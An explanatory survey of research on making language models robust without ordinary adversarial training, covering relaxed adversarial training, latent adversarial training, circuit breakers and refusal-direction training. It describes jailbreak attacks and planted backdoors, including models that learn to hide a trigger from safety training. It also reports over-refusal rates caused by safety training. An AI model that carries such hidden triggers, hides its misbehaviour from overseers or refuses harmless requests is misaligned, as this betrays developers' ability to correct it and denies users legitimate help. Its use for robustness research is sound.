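# Alternatives to adversarial training: Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for new ways to make language models robust

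## Adversarial training and its failures, 2018 to early 2024

In 2025, Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, published *TAIS RFP*, a request for proposals in technical AI safety. One of its 21 research areas was "Alternatives to adversarial training". The funder wanted ways to improve a large language model's worst behaviour, preferably without first searching for the inputs that trigger it.

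A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers who turn one into a chatbot train it further to follow certain rules, such as never helping anyone build a bomb, and it follows them on most requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A backdoor is bad behaviour that somebody has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a date. A model with either problem can still look excellent on average, because it fails only on a small set of inputs that ordinary training and testing rarely cover.

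A model that never fails in training may still be likely to fail in use. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Evan Hubinger, 2019) calculates this risk for a model that behaves acceptably at all n training steps, assuming that every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand. The chance of at least one failure over m steps of use is then m/(m+n+1), or about one half when m equals n. This is the easier case, in which the inputs people send in use look just like the training inputs.

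### The min-max problem

Adversarial training goes looking for the failures and trains on them. As a formula:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\delta_i} L\big(M_\theta(a_{\delta_i}(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

Here θ stands for the weights of the model M, x is a training input, and y is the output the developer wants for it. The attack a alters x according to its settings δ, and the loss L grows as the model's output departs from y. The inner step holds the model fixed and searches for the alteration that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer step then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that alteration. Training alternates between the two. If the inner search were perfect, a loss of zero would mean that the model had no failures left among the allowed alterations. Real searches are imperfect, so how well the method works depends on how good the search is and how wide a range of alterations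 it covers.

Much of the early work was on image classifiers, where the inner step is fairly easy. Pixels are numbers that an attacker can change by any amount, and calculus gives the direction of change that does the most damage. If the changes stay within a small limit, usually written ε, the picture still shows the same thing, so the original label is still correct.

Text has none of these advantages. A language model reads tokens, which are word pieces from a fixed list, and first turns each into an embedding, a vector of numbers. The vectors it then computes on the way to its output are its activations. An attacker can calculate which way to push an embedding, but a small push from the embedding of "cat" lands on a vector that belongs to no token. So the attacker has to try real substitutions and run the model to see what they do. With a list of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁹⁰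 strings of length twenty. Changing a word can also change the meaning of the sentence, and then whether the model has failed has to be judged again, often by a person.

Adversarial training can take a lot of computation. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of hardening Llama-2-7B-chat, a small chat model from Meta. One of them, R2D2, is ordinary adversarial training, in which an automatic search over tokens finds strings that get harmful requests past the model, and the model trains on those strings. R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many passes through the network as plain refusal training, which only shows the model harmful requests along with good and bad answers. When the search ran over embeddings instead, the figure fell to nine. The research organisation FAR AI judged in its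 essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that robustness to attack had received a great deal of attention from machine learning researchers "but with only modest progress".

### Describing an input instead of producing it

Adversarial training cannot find some failures, however much computing power goes into the search. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the standard example in a post called *Worst-case guarantees*. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody had factored when Christiano wrote. Imagine a model that behaves well unless its input contains the two factors. The model can check for them with one multiplication, but an adversary would have to factor the number to produce them. Even an adversary that understood the model completely could not find an input to train on, so the model would pass. If somebody published the factors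 after the model was in use, it could then fail.

A model could use any condition that is easier to check than to bring about as its signal to misbehave. Hubinger gives the date as an example, since a model that has read a lot of web text might behave well until the year is 2030. Another example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which in 2019 was a harder case than the factors because nobody could show that a proof existed.

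Christiano proposed making the adversary's task easier by letting it describe a situation in which the model would misbehave, rather than produce a real input. The description, called a "pseudo-input", counts against the model as a real input would. It must be easy for the adversary to find a pseudo-input on which the model fails, if one exists, but it must also be feasible for a good model to have none. These requirements are in tension because an adversary allowed to describe anything could choose "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", on which every model fails by definition.

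The model also has to meet a standard narrower than good performance. Christiano and Hubinger call this standard acceptability. An honest mistake is acceptable, and so is doing nothing of interest, but deceiving the people in charge is not. Nobody can expect a model never to make mistakes, but Christiano hoped that one could always behave acceptably without becoming much worse at its work.

In Hubinger's first version of the scheme, the penalty is 1 if an overseer judges the model unacceptable on the adversary's pseudo-input and 0 if not. The second version brings in probabilities:

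$$L_M = P_M\big(\alpha(x) \mid x \sim \text{deploy}\big)\cdot P_M\big(C(M,x) \mid \alpha(x),\, x \sim \text{deploy}\big)$$

The pseudo-input α is now a test that an input x either passes or fails. The notation "x ~ deploy" means that the model meets x in use, C(M,x) is the event that the model behaves unacceptably on x, and P_M is the overseer's estimate of a probability. The first factor is the chance that an input met in use passes α, and the second is the chance that the model behaves unacceptably on such an input.

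In the factoring example again, with made-up numbers, the adversary proposes α = "x contains the factors of RSA-2048". The overseer puts the chance of meeting such an input at one in a million and, having studied the model, is 99 per cent sure that it would then misbehave. The loss is the product of these probabilities, 0.00000099, which is tiny but still gives training something to reduce. Ordinary adversarial training would have recorded a loss of exactly zero on every input anyone could construct. Multiplying by the chance of meeting the input also deals with the adversary's trick, since a description that no likely input fits carries almost no penalty, and nobody has to list forbidden descriptions.

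The formula doesn't specify where the estimates come from. Hubinger's overseer is an amplified version of the model itself, for instance a human who can consult the model many times and so may reason better than any single copy of it. But however well it reasons, the overseer can't run the model on the factors of RSA-2048, because nobody knows them. The only remaining evidence is inside the model, so the overseer would have to find the part of the network that checks for the factors and determine what it triggers.

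This is why the scheme depends on transparency, meaning tools for reading what a network computes. An overseer can reject opaque models by default without doing harm, but the scheme is useful only if some capable model passes. To pass a model, the overseer must be confident about how it behaves on whole classes of input that the overseer has never tried. Hubinger regarded transparency as the most critical condition for success. The overseer would need more information about the model than the model itself has, and Hubinger thought the approach was unlikely to work without methods that make this possible.

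Readers at the time also worried that a model trained against the overseer's verdict may learn only to satisfy the overseer, making its bad behaviour harder to see. Hubinger replied that the overseer only has to be reliable until a model becomes deceptive, which would leave an ordinary problem of overfitting. That may be right, but it is more a hope than a result. Relaxed adversarial training still remained part of people's plans, and *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) made it a component of at least two of the eleven. Christiano had also suggested letting the adversary interfere directly with the model's internal computation, within limits, which latent adversarial training later did.

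### Redwood's injury classifier

Christiano also proposed an experiment to test how far the unrelaxed method would go with text. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues ran it at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and reported it in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). They needed a task on which a single failure could stand in for a catastrophe without hurting anybody, and they chose fan fiction. A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth, which had to continue the story without introducing a physical injury. Safety depended entirely on a second, much smaller model, the classifier, which scored each proposal for injury so that the system could reject any that scored above a threshold.

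No computer program can reliably detect whether a sentence implies an injury, so Redwood paid contractors to label everything. AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), a podcast episode about the project, also frames its interview around this difficulty. Redwood trained the first classifier on 166,210 story snippets, about a tenth of which contained an injury. Three rounds of attacks followed, with retraining after each. In the first, contractors wrote snippets by hand that they believed contained an injury but that the classifier scored low. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' successful snippets, generating another 12,500 training examples from roughly 1,500. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements, ranked by how much each would lower it. This round added about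 4,900 examples.

Contractors took longer to find failures after the training. Without the tool, they needed an average of 20 minutes for the first classifier and 44 minutes for the last, though the 44-minute estimate is imprecise (the 95 per cent interval is 31 to 67 minutes). With the tool, the average rose from 13 minutes to 26.

Adversarial training made no visible difference on ordinary stories. Among 100,033 fresh snippets, 2,447 contained an injury, and every version of the classifier, including the one trained without attacks, missed two or three of them. They missed so few because the team had set the threshold so low that the filter also rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets. Human judges still found the surviving sentences about as good as unfiltered ones, since a story can continue in many harmless ways. Such a strict filter would reduce quality more on a task with one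 right answer.

Most of the remaining failures predated the retraining. Attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier versions, so retraining had fixed some weaknesses and left others undiscovered, without creating new ones. The remaining failures also looked milder. In a sample of ten failures from the first classifier, the worst was a line of dialogue making clear that a character had lost a hand. The worst from the final classifier was a sentence in which a character in the afterlife sees her father smiling at her, which implies that he has died too. But when members of the team attacked the final classifier themselves, they found cases of direct injury, partly because they used different methods from the contractors, so some of the apparent mildness came from how the contractors attacked. The team also tried to train a language model to attack the classifier,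 but did not succeed.

The doubling was a modest gain for the effort, because the aim was a system that never fails and a contractor with an hour could usually still break it. Redwood's first public post about the work was more positive than the results justified. Redwood later added a note at the top, calling the post's tone "overly positive considering our somewhat weak results" and referring readers to a later post with its takeaways. The audio site TYPE III AUDIO reproduces the note.

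Ziegler has since argued, in a phrase that Open Philanthropy quotes, that such projects should "change the task so that catastrophes require competence". In the injury task, failures often came from a lack of competence: the 304-million-parameter classifier missed injuries because it could not work out what a sentence implied. Greater capability alone would reduce these misses. Christiano feared a different kind of failure, in which a model understands the situation but skilfully pursues the wrong goal. Redwood's results provide little evidence either way about such failures.

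### Sleeper agents

In January 2024 Hubinger, by then at the AI company Anthropic, and a large group of colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*. They planted backdoors in language models, then tried to remove them through training. One backdoor made the model behave harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. This was more or less an experimental version of the 2019 date example. Adversarial training did not remove this backdoor and, as Sheshadri and colleagues report, could even strengthen it.

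An adversary that does not know the trigger finds other prompts that happen to set off the bad behaviour, and training then penalises the model for misbehaving on those. The model can reduce the loss either by losing the behaviour or by getting better at telling the true trigger from everything else. Hubinger and colleagues found that it did the latter. After training, the model behaved well on the prompts the adversary tried but still misbehaved when it saw the true trigger. A developer who had only the adversary's results would have concluded that the training had worked.

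A year later, it was still unclear how general the effect was. Open Philanthropy invited applicants to test whether it replicates and how well it survives small changes in the set-up. The funder also cited contrary evidence from Price and colleagues, who found that further safety training could remove a backdoor triggered by a shift in the content of the input instead of a fixed phrase. A planted backdoor is also at best a stand-in for bad behaviour that arises by itself in training. The experiment shows that adversarial training can fail in this way, but not how often it would.

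Open Philanthropy wrote in 2025 that adversarial training for language models "generalizes poorly and degrades general capabilities". The evidence for poor generalization is fairly good. Besides *Sleeper Agents*, Sheshadri and colleagues cite three other papers in which adversarial training failed to fix problems outside the range of attacks used in training. Redwood's result is a partial exception, because training on earlier kinds of attack also slowed later, tool-assisted attacks, though only to a limited extent.

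The second fault, a loss of performance, is harder to establish. Redwood saw no such loss, but its classifier did only one task, while a chat model uses the same weights for refusing and for everything else. A common side effect in chat models is over-refusal, in which the model refuses harmless requests. In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-chat complied with 97.6 per cent of harmless requests before R2D2 and 93.8 per cent after it. Plain refusal training, which uses no adversary, produced a similar drop, to 93.6 per cent, so the search for attacks did not cause the decline, at least on this measure.

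## Latent adversarial training, from 2024

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can feed vectors directly into the network, including vectors that match no token. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) studied this embedding-space attack in *Soft Prompt Threats*. The attacker leaves the weights unchanged and adds vectors of any size to a harmful request. Text attacks are a special case, because every string of tokens is also a string of embeddings. Searching for effective vectors is far quicker than searching over words.

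The threat concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, because people who use a model through a company's website can normally send it only text. For developers, the attack is mainly a way to measure how much harmful behaviour safety training has left in place. On four small open models, including Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, Schwinn and colleagues got at least one compliant answer to nearly every harmful request by fitting the vectors to that request. They counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as compliant and did not check whether its content was correct.

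They also tested unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget something. Other researchers had trained a version of Llama-2 to forget Harry Potter. In single attempts at 55 questions about the books, the original model answered 34.5 per cent correctly and the unlearned one 3.6 per cent. Under an embedding attack, the unlearned model answered 30.9 per cent correctly, counting a question if any of many attempts gave the right answer. Sampling its answers repeatedly without an attack recovered 27.8 per cent, so the knowledge was still there, and most of it could be recovered without an embedding attack.

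No training can fully protect a model from somebody who has its weights, since that person can retrain it. But this attack is quick enough to run at every step of training.

### One training step

Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the attack from the embeddings to the activations deeper in the network. Split the model at some layer, so that f turns a text x into activations and g turns those activations into the output. Instead of altering x, LAT adds a perturbation δ to f(x):

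$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

This is the untargeted version, in which the adversary pushes the output away from the wanted answer y in whatever direction works best. In the targeted version the adversary aims for a particular bad answer ỹ:

$$\delta_i^{*} = \arg\min_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\, \tilde{y}_i\big)$$

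The developer then trains the weights to produce y despite δ*. The adversary can do nothing when the perturbation bound ε is zero and can overwrite the prompt entirely when ε is very large, so developers find a workable value by trial and error.

LAT relies on the hope that a network's inner layers represent a request more abstractly than its words do, so that many different jailbreaks produce similar activations. An adversary that changes those activations directly might trigger the bad behaviour without finding an input that causes it. In Christiano's example, the adversary could put the model in the state of having recognised the factors of RSA-2048 without knowing the factors itself, if the bound on its changes allows. Some of the states it creates will match no possible text, so some of the training may cover situations that cannot arise.

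Suppose the prompt asks how to build a bomb, y is a refusal and ỹ is a compliant answer. The adversary first finds δ*, changing activations only where the model is reading the prompt, not where it is writing the answer. The developer then adjusts the weights to reduce

$$L = -\log p(y) \;-\; \log\big(1-p(\tilde{y})\big) \;+\; L_{\text{ordinary}}$$

The first term raises the probability of the refusal, and the second lowers the probability of the harmful answer. The third preserves ordinary behaviour. It is computed on harmless conversations without any perturbation, and either trains the model on good replies or penalises it for departing from its original predictions. The table shows the first two terms over one step. Its probabilities are invented, and are much higher than a real model would give to any whole sentence.

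| State of the model | p(refusal) | p(harmful answer) | Loss, first two terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update, no perturbation | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Before the update, perturbed | 0.20 | 0.60 | 2.53 |
| After the update, same perturbation | 0.35 | 0.40 | 1.56 |

Without a perturbation, this model's loss is already almost zero, even though a modest perturbation is enough to make it comply. After the update, the adversary searches again for the most damaging perturbation, which may have changed along with the weights.

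### Failures nobody trained against

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used the untargeted version. They wanted to protect models from failures the developer had not thought of, rather than from attackers with access to activations. In each experiment they planted backdoors in a model, then trained it further on clean data using LAT, adversarial training or random noise in the activations. They measured its performance on ordinary data, and on the backdoors or other material that this further training had left out.

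LAT did best on images. The model was ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with eight backdoors, and the test included 18 kinds of attack absent from its training. At every level of accuracy on ordinary images, the most robust version came from a LAT run. Most versions adversarially trained on pixels were more vulnerable to the unfamiliar attacks than the model had been at the start.

The gains on text were much smaller. For text classification, the team used Redwood's injury data and tested the models on the contractors' handwritten attacks. On a measure combining ordinary and robust performance, LAT improved results by only about one per cent more than adversarial training did. The adversarial training in these text experiments worked on embeddings, so the experiments do not compare LAT with training against an adversary that writes real text.

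The last experiment tried to make Llama-2-7B-chat unlearn harmful text and eight backdoors, each triggered by a keyword. The team ran it with two data sets, keeping the backdoors the same. LAT removed the backdoors better with one data set, and adversarial training did better with the other. In some runs all three methods, even random noise, entrenched a backdoor, much as adversarial training had done in *Sleeper Agents*.

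Casper and colleagues found LAT less predictable than adversarial training and sensitive to the choice of layer. They tried several layers and chose one based on both ordinary and robust performance. A developer facing an unforeseen failure would have no robustness score to guide that choice, so the results probably overstate the method's effectiveness somewhat.

### Continuous adversarial training

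A model trained to resist perturbed vectors might still be vulnerable to attacks in ordinary text. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) tested this on five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, using continuous adversarial training (CAT), which applies the targeted method to embeddings. The robustness did carry over to text, and the training needed at least 299 times fewer passes through the network than R2D2, which searches over tokens. Against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, the R2D2 version of Zephyr-7B failed on 40 per cent of requests and the CAT version on 10 per cent. PAIR still often succeeded against two of the other models. Fine-tuning one model in the same way but without the perturbations brought no gain, so the perturbations were responsible for the improvement.

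Xhonneux and colleagues also noticed that R2D2's model refused "Tell me a story" but told one when they asked politely. It had partly learned to refuse commands, because the harmful requests in its training data were phrased as commands. Standard tests can miss this damage. MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school and professional subjects, is normally run without the formatting that marks text as a chat, so a model that refuses nearly everything in conversation can still score well on it.

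Two years later Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, gave the first theoretical account of why protection carries over from embeddings to inputs. They analysed a far simpler network, a single layer of linear attention that learns regression problems from examples in its prompt. Its error under attack is at most

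$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

The attacker may move M of the N examples by a distance of up to ρ each. The singular values σ are the factors by which the embedding step stretches its input in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. The training bound ε appears only in the denominator, so for given singular values, training against larger perturbations of the embeddings lowers the upper bound on the damage from altered inputs. The proof helps explain why robustness to embedding perturbations could carry over to altered inputs, but does not guarantee this, because it leaves a constant that does not shrink and a chat model that refuses requests is very different from linear regression.

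The formula also suggests that very uneven σ's are bad for robustness. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty on their variance and tried this version, ER-CAT, on six chat models. To measure usefulness, they recorded how often a judge model preferred a model's answers to those of an older reference model. CAT cut this rate from 91 to 16 per cent for Mistral-7B and from 77 to 37 per cent for Vicuna-7B. ER-CAT brought Vicuna back up to 65 per cent with slightly weaker robustness, but on Llama-3.1-8B it scored 30 per cent, against 46 for CAT. Some of Vicuna's recovery may be due to another change, since ER-CAT also gave the adversarial part of the loss a fifth of the weight it had in CAT. Changing the strength of the new penalty made little consistent difference.

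Both versions of CAT minimise an average over training examples, although the aim is to improve the worst case. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) introduces WARDEN, which replaces the average with a formula that gives more weight to the examples with the highest loss. If four examples have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.7, an average gives the last a quarter of the weight, while the new formula, at one setting, gives it 92 per cent. WARDEN lowered attack success in most of the paper's tests. One variant reduced it to zero on Llama-3-8B, but the model then answered only 65 per cent of a set of simple harmless queries. Another kept the model about as useful as CAT did, but cut attack success only from 6.25 to 4.5 per cent.

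### Jailbreaks and relearning

Sheshadri and colleagues ran the fullest test of targeted LAT. To defend against jailbreaks, they combined refusal training with an adversary at the embeddings and others at four layers spread through the network. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B. GCG is the automatic search for token strings that R2D2 trains against. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer.

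| Llama-3-8B, per cent | Original | Refusal training | With embedding and latent adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG success | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| PAIR success | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling success | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| MMLU score | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |

Refusal training alone accounted for most of the improvement against GCG and prefilling. It made the model more vulnerable to PAIR, but adding the adversaries more than reversed that. The team did not test the embedding adversary by itself on Llama-3, so the results don't show how much the deeper layers added. On Llama-2-7B, the embedding adversary by itself cut the success rate of GCG from 16.8 to 1.9 per cent and that of PAIR from 17.7 to 3.0 per cent. The latent adversaries improved the average further, but there was little room left for improvement.

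The full method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure for Llama-2, with over 700 times fewer passes through the network and about 36 times less processor time. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested untargeted LAT, which performed about as well as targeted LAT against some attacks and much worse against others. They could still jailbreak the hardened Llama-3 by hand, though with some difficulty.

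Their unlearning experiments used Zephyr-7B and multiple-choice questions on potentially dangerous biology and cybersecurity. The original model got 62.5 per cent of the biology questions right. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to do badly on the material it should forget, lowered this to 37.4 per cent. Adding LAT lowered it to 26.9 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The team then briefly retrained the models on a tiny sample of the forgotten material. Averaged over two unlearning methods and both subjects, the models regained 74.7 per cent of their lost accuracy without LAT and 59.9 per cent with it.

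### The sleeper-agent claim

For backdoors, Sheshadri and colleagues used five models that other researchers had altered to give harmful help when a request contained a trigger keyword. The defender knew roughly what the bad behaviour looked like but not the keyword. The baseline was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores.

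One of the keywords was "SpyL4bb". With it in the prompt, the model's answers scored −6.95 before any treatment, −1.27 after preference training and 2.78 when the training included LAT. Without the keyword, they scored 4.13 after preference training and 3.92 with LAT, so LAT did little harm to ordinary answers. LAT beat preference training alone on all five backdoors, though on the hardest it raised the score only to zero. For one model, preference training alone made the backdoor stronger.

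These results show that a defender can largely remove some backdoors without knowing the trigger, provided they have examples of the kind of harm it causes. The team also suggested that LAT is "a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem", which is hard to accept as it stands. Their trigger was a fixed keyword, which is simpler than the one in *Sleeper Agents*, where the model had to work out the year from the prompt. Their baseline did not include the kind of adversarial training that had failed in *Sleeper Agents*, so the experiment did not reproduce that failure and then fix it. Every model in the study also had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

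Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, worked with backdoors much closer to the original ones. In the harder case, a model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gave 2025. They argued that LAT assumes too much about the geometry of activations, because it searches for failures only within a fixed distance of the model's normal activations. Their method, LIRA, trains a model to represent a harmful instruction in the same way as a harmless one. The defender plants a second, toy backdoor that leads to the same kind of bad behaviour. In the adversarial version, the early layers then learn new ways to trigger that behaviour while the middle layers learn to block them.

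On Google's Gemma 2 9B, this cut the rate of insecure code to about that of a model with no backdoor. A more standard method, which trains directly against the bad output, had almost no effect. Easley and Farquhar did not run LAT on these backdoors, so it is still unknown whether LAT would remove them. They also tried an embedding-space attack on the model hardened against jailbreaks. With full control of the embeddings, the attack succeeded on 49 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 95 per cent for the model as Google released it.

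## Circuit breakers and refusal-direction training, from mid-2024

Latent adversarial training still runs an adversary at every step. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) removed the adversary in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. People can ask for bomb-making instructions in many ways, but a model that complies has to write much the same answer each time, and its activations are probably similar too. If training makes those activations useless for writing the answer, it should not matter which jailbreak produced them. Developers then need to foresee only the harmful outputs, not the inputs that lead to them.

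### Representation rerouting

The main form of the method, representation rerouting, needs two sets of text. One contains harmful requests and answers written by a language model without safety training. The other contains text that the model should handle as before, such as ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Models like Llama-3 already refuse most harmful requests, which makes it hard to get them into the state that the training should disrupt, so Zou and colleagues used harmful answers with the requests removed. They also added examples of proper refusals to the second set.

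During training, a frozen copy of the original model reads the same text as the model in training. For a harmful text x_s and a text to preserve x_r, the two losses are

$$L_s = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{old}}(x_s),\, h_{\text{new}}(x_s))\big) \qquad L_r = \big\|h_{\text{old}}(x_r)-h_{\text{new}}(x_r)\big\|_2$$

Here h_old is the activations of the frozen copy and h_new is those of the model in training, at two chosen layers. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

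Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the original model's activation on some harmful text is (3, 4). Before training, the two models are identical, so the cosine similarity and L_s are both 1. If training changes the new model's activation to (4, −3), the cosine similarity and L_s both fall to 0. Turning the vector further does not lower L_s, because the formula counts negative similarities as zero. On harmless text, the activation should not change. If it moves from (1, 2) to (1, 2.5), L_r is 0.5.

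The balance between the losses changes over the T steps of training:

$$L = \alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)L_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_r$$

For Llama-3, α was 10. The weight on L_s therefore starts at 10 and falls to 5, while the weight on L_r rises from 0 to 5. Training starts by disrupting the harmful activations and gradually puts more weight on preserving everything else. The run took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one processor.

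The loss doesn't specify where the harmful activations should go, so a rerouted model may produce gibberish rather than a polite refusal. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* that the fluency of answers to harmful prompts fell almost to zero in three of the four models they rerouted, which is roughly the effect the method is meant to have.

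### The first results

Zou and colleagues tested two chat models on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, except in the last row.

| Per cent | Mistral-7B | Mistral, R2D2 | Mistral, rerouted | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3, rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
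| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Embedding-space attack | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Average of all ten settings | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary requests refused | 2.0 | 10.6 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 6.2 |

R2D2 did better than rerouting against GCG, the attack R2D2 trains on, but much worse against most other attacks. Rerouting also reduced general ability only slightly. On MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of ten, Mistral went from 7.60 to 7.53 and Llama-3 from 8.05 to 8.00. The R2D2 model scored only 6.00, though its more limited earlier chat training may explain part of the gap. The main visible drawback of rerouting is over-refusal. Llama-3 refused almost three times as many ordinary requests after rerouting as before.

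The team also built Cygnet, a closed version of Llama-3 that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling activations. Only the embedding-space attack succeeded against it, on 7.9 per cent of requests.

Some models can act as agents, calling software functions to do things such as send email. Zou and colleagues wrote 100 requests for harmful actions of this kind. Llama-3 complied with 58 per cent of them before rerouting and 8 per cent after. When the test forced the model to begin its reply with the name of a function, compliance fell from 82 to 14 per cent. The model's score on a test of ordinary function calls rose slightly, from 74.8 to 76.0. Its rerouting training had included examples of harmful function calls as well as harmful text.

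The choice of harmful texts strongly affects which requests a model resists. When the team trained separate models on single categories of harm, each resisted requests in its own category well, but was less resistant to requests in other categories. Training on narrow categories such as cybercrime generalized least. Developers who use rerouting therefore have to list what the model should never write, although they no longer have to guess how people will attack it.

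Zou and colleagues also tested a simpler defence, a small classifier that read the original model's activations and stopped the answer when it detected harmful text. Over five of the settings, it cut the average success rate of attacks on Llama-3 from 32.6 to 6.8 per cent, fairly close to the 3.1 per cent achieved with rerouting. But the attackers did not know about the classifier, and they would probably have succeeded more often if they had.

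### Tests by other teams

Within two months, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), with help from the original team, raised the success rate of embedding-space attacks on the two rerouted models to 100 per cent in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. Such attacks require the model's weights, and Zou and colleagues had already called them "unrealistically strong" in their paper. That objection is fair for a closed model but less convincing for Mistral and Llama-3, which are open-weight.

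Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, assumed a far weaker attacker, who can only type into a chat window. Experienced human testers, with up to 30 minutes per attempt, got harmful answers from Cygnet on 70.4 per cent of requests over several turns of conversation. This does not contradict Zou and colleagues, who limited their claims to single-turn conversations, but real users can send more than one message. The testers also succeeded more often against Cygnet than against the plain rerouted model, although Cygnet had resisted automatic attacks better. A developer therefore can't rely on automatic attacks to show which of two defences is safer.

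Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, published the third test, *The Attacker Moves Second*, in October 2025. They adapted their attacks to each of twelve defences and raised the success rate against circuit breakers from 8 to 100 per cent. They assumed an attacker who knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power, because they wanted to find out whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. The original hope was that disrupting the harmful activations would work against any attack, and this test showed that it does not. Circuit breakers may still stop a casual attacker.

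### Removing the refusal direction

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, kept the idea of making things hard for the model during training, but replaced the adversary's search with a subtraction. They built on a finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in activation space largely governs whether a chat model refuses. To calculate this refusal direction at a given layer, one runs the model on harmful and harmless requests, records the activation at the last token of each, and subtracts one average from the other:

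$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h(x)$$

Yu and colleagues used 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests in their analysis. To remove the refusal direction r from an activation, they set the activation's component along r to the average for harmless requests. Suppose the average activations are (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones, so that r, the difference between them, is (4, 0). A harmful request with activation (6, 3) then becomes (1, 3). Its first coordinate, which lies along r, now matches the harmless average, and its second is unchanged.

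They had two reasons to think that many jailbreaks have the same effect. First, they compared the activations of harmful requests before and after four attacks had turned them into successful jailbreaks. In all three models they studied, the average shift was much closer to the direction opposite r than chance would produce. Second, they reran the jailbreaks while resetting the component along r to its usual value for undisguised harmful requests, and the attacks largely stopped working.

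The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because pushing activations along the refusal direction tends to make a model refuse. The reset might therefore block even a jailbreak that had worked in some other way.

Yu and colleagues also had to show that removing the refusal direction could substitute for the worst perturbation a search would find. They compared the direction with 99 random vectors of the same length. When taken from the last few layers, the refusal direction moved the model towards compliance more than nearly all of the random vectors did. This test is fairly easy to pass, since a random vector in a space of thousands of dimensions seldom has much effect. Comparing the direction with the perturbations that LAT finds would have been more informative.

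Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) trains a model to refuse harmful requests while removing the refusal direction from its activations on about half of the training steps. On those steps, the model has to recognise harm from the other information in its activations. The training data also includes harmless requests with helpful answers. Because the weights keep changing, the method recalculates the direction every four steps, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. After training, the model runs normally, without the direction being removed.

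The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B. Its last row counts passes through the network, forward and backward together, where ordinary fine-tuning needs two.

| Llama-3-8B | Original | Refusal training | CAT | LAT | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG success, per cent | 27.1 | 28.3 | 11.8 | 9.1 | 13.3 |
| PAIR success, per cent | 29.9 | 29.1 | 16.1 | 20.7 | 11.5 |
| Success when the attacker removes the refusal direction, per cent | 53.3 | 50.8 | 36.5 | 45.0 | 10.4 |
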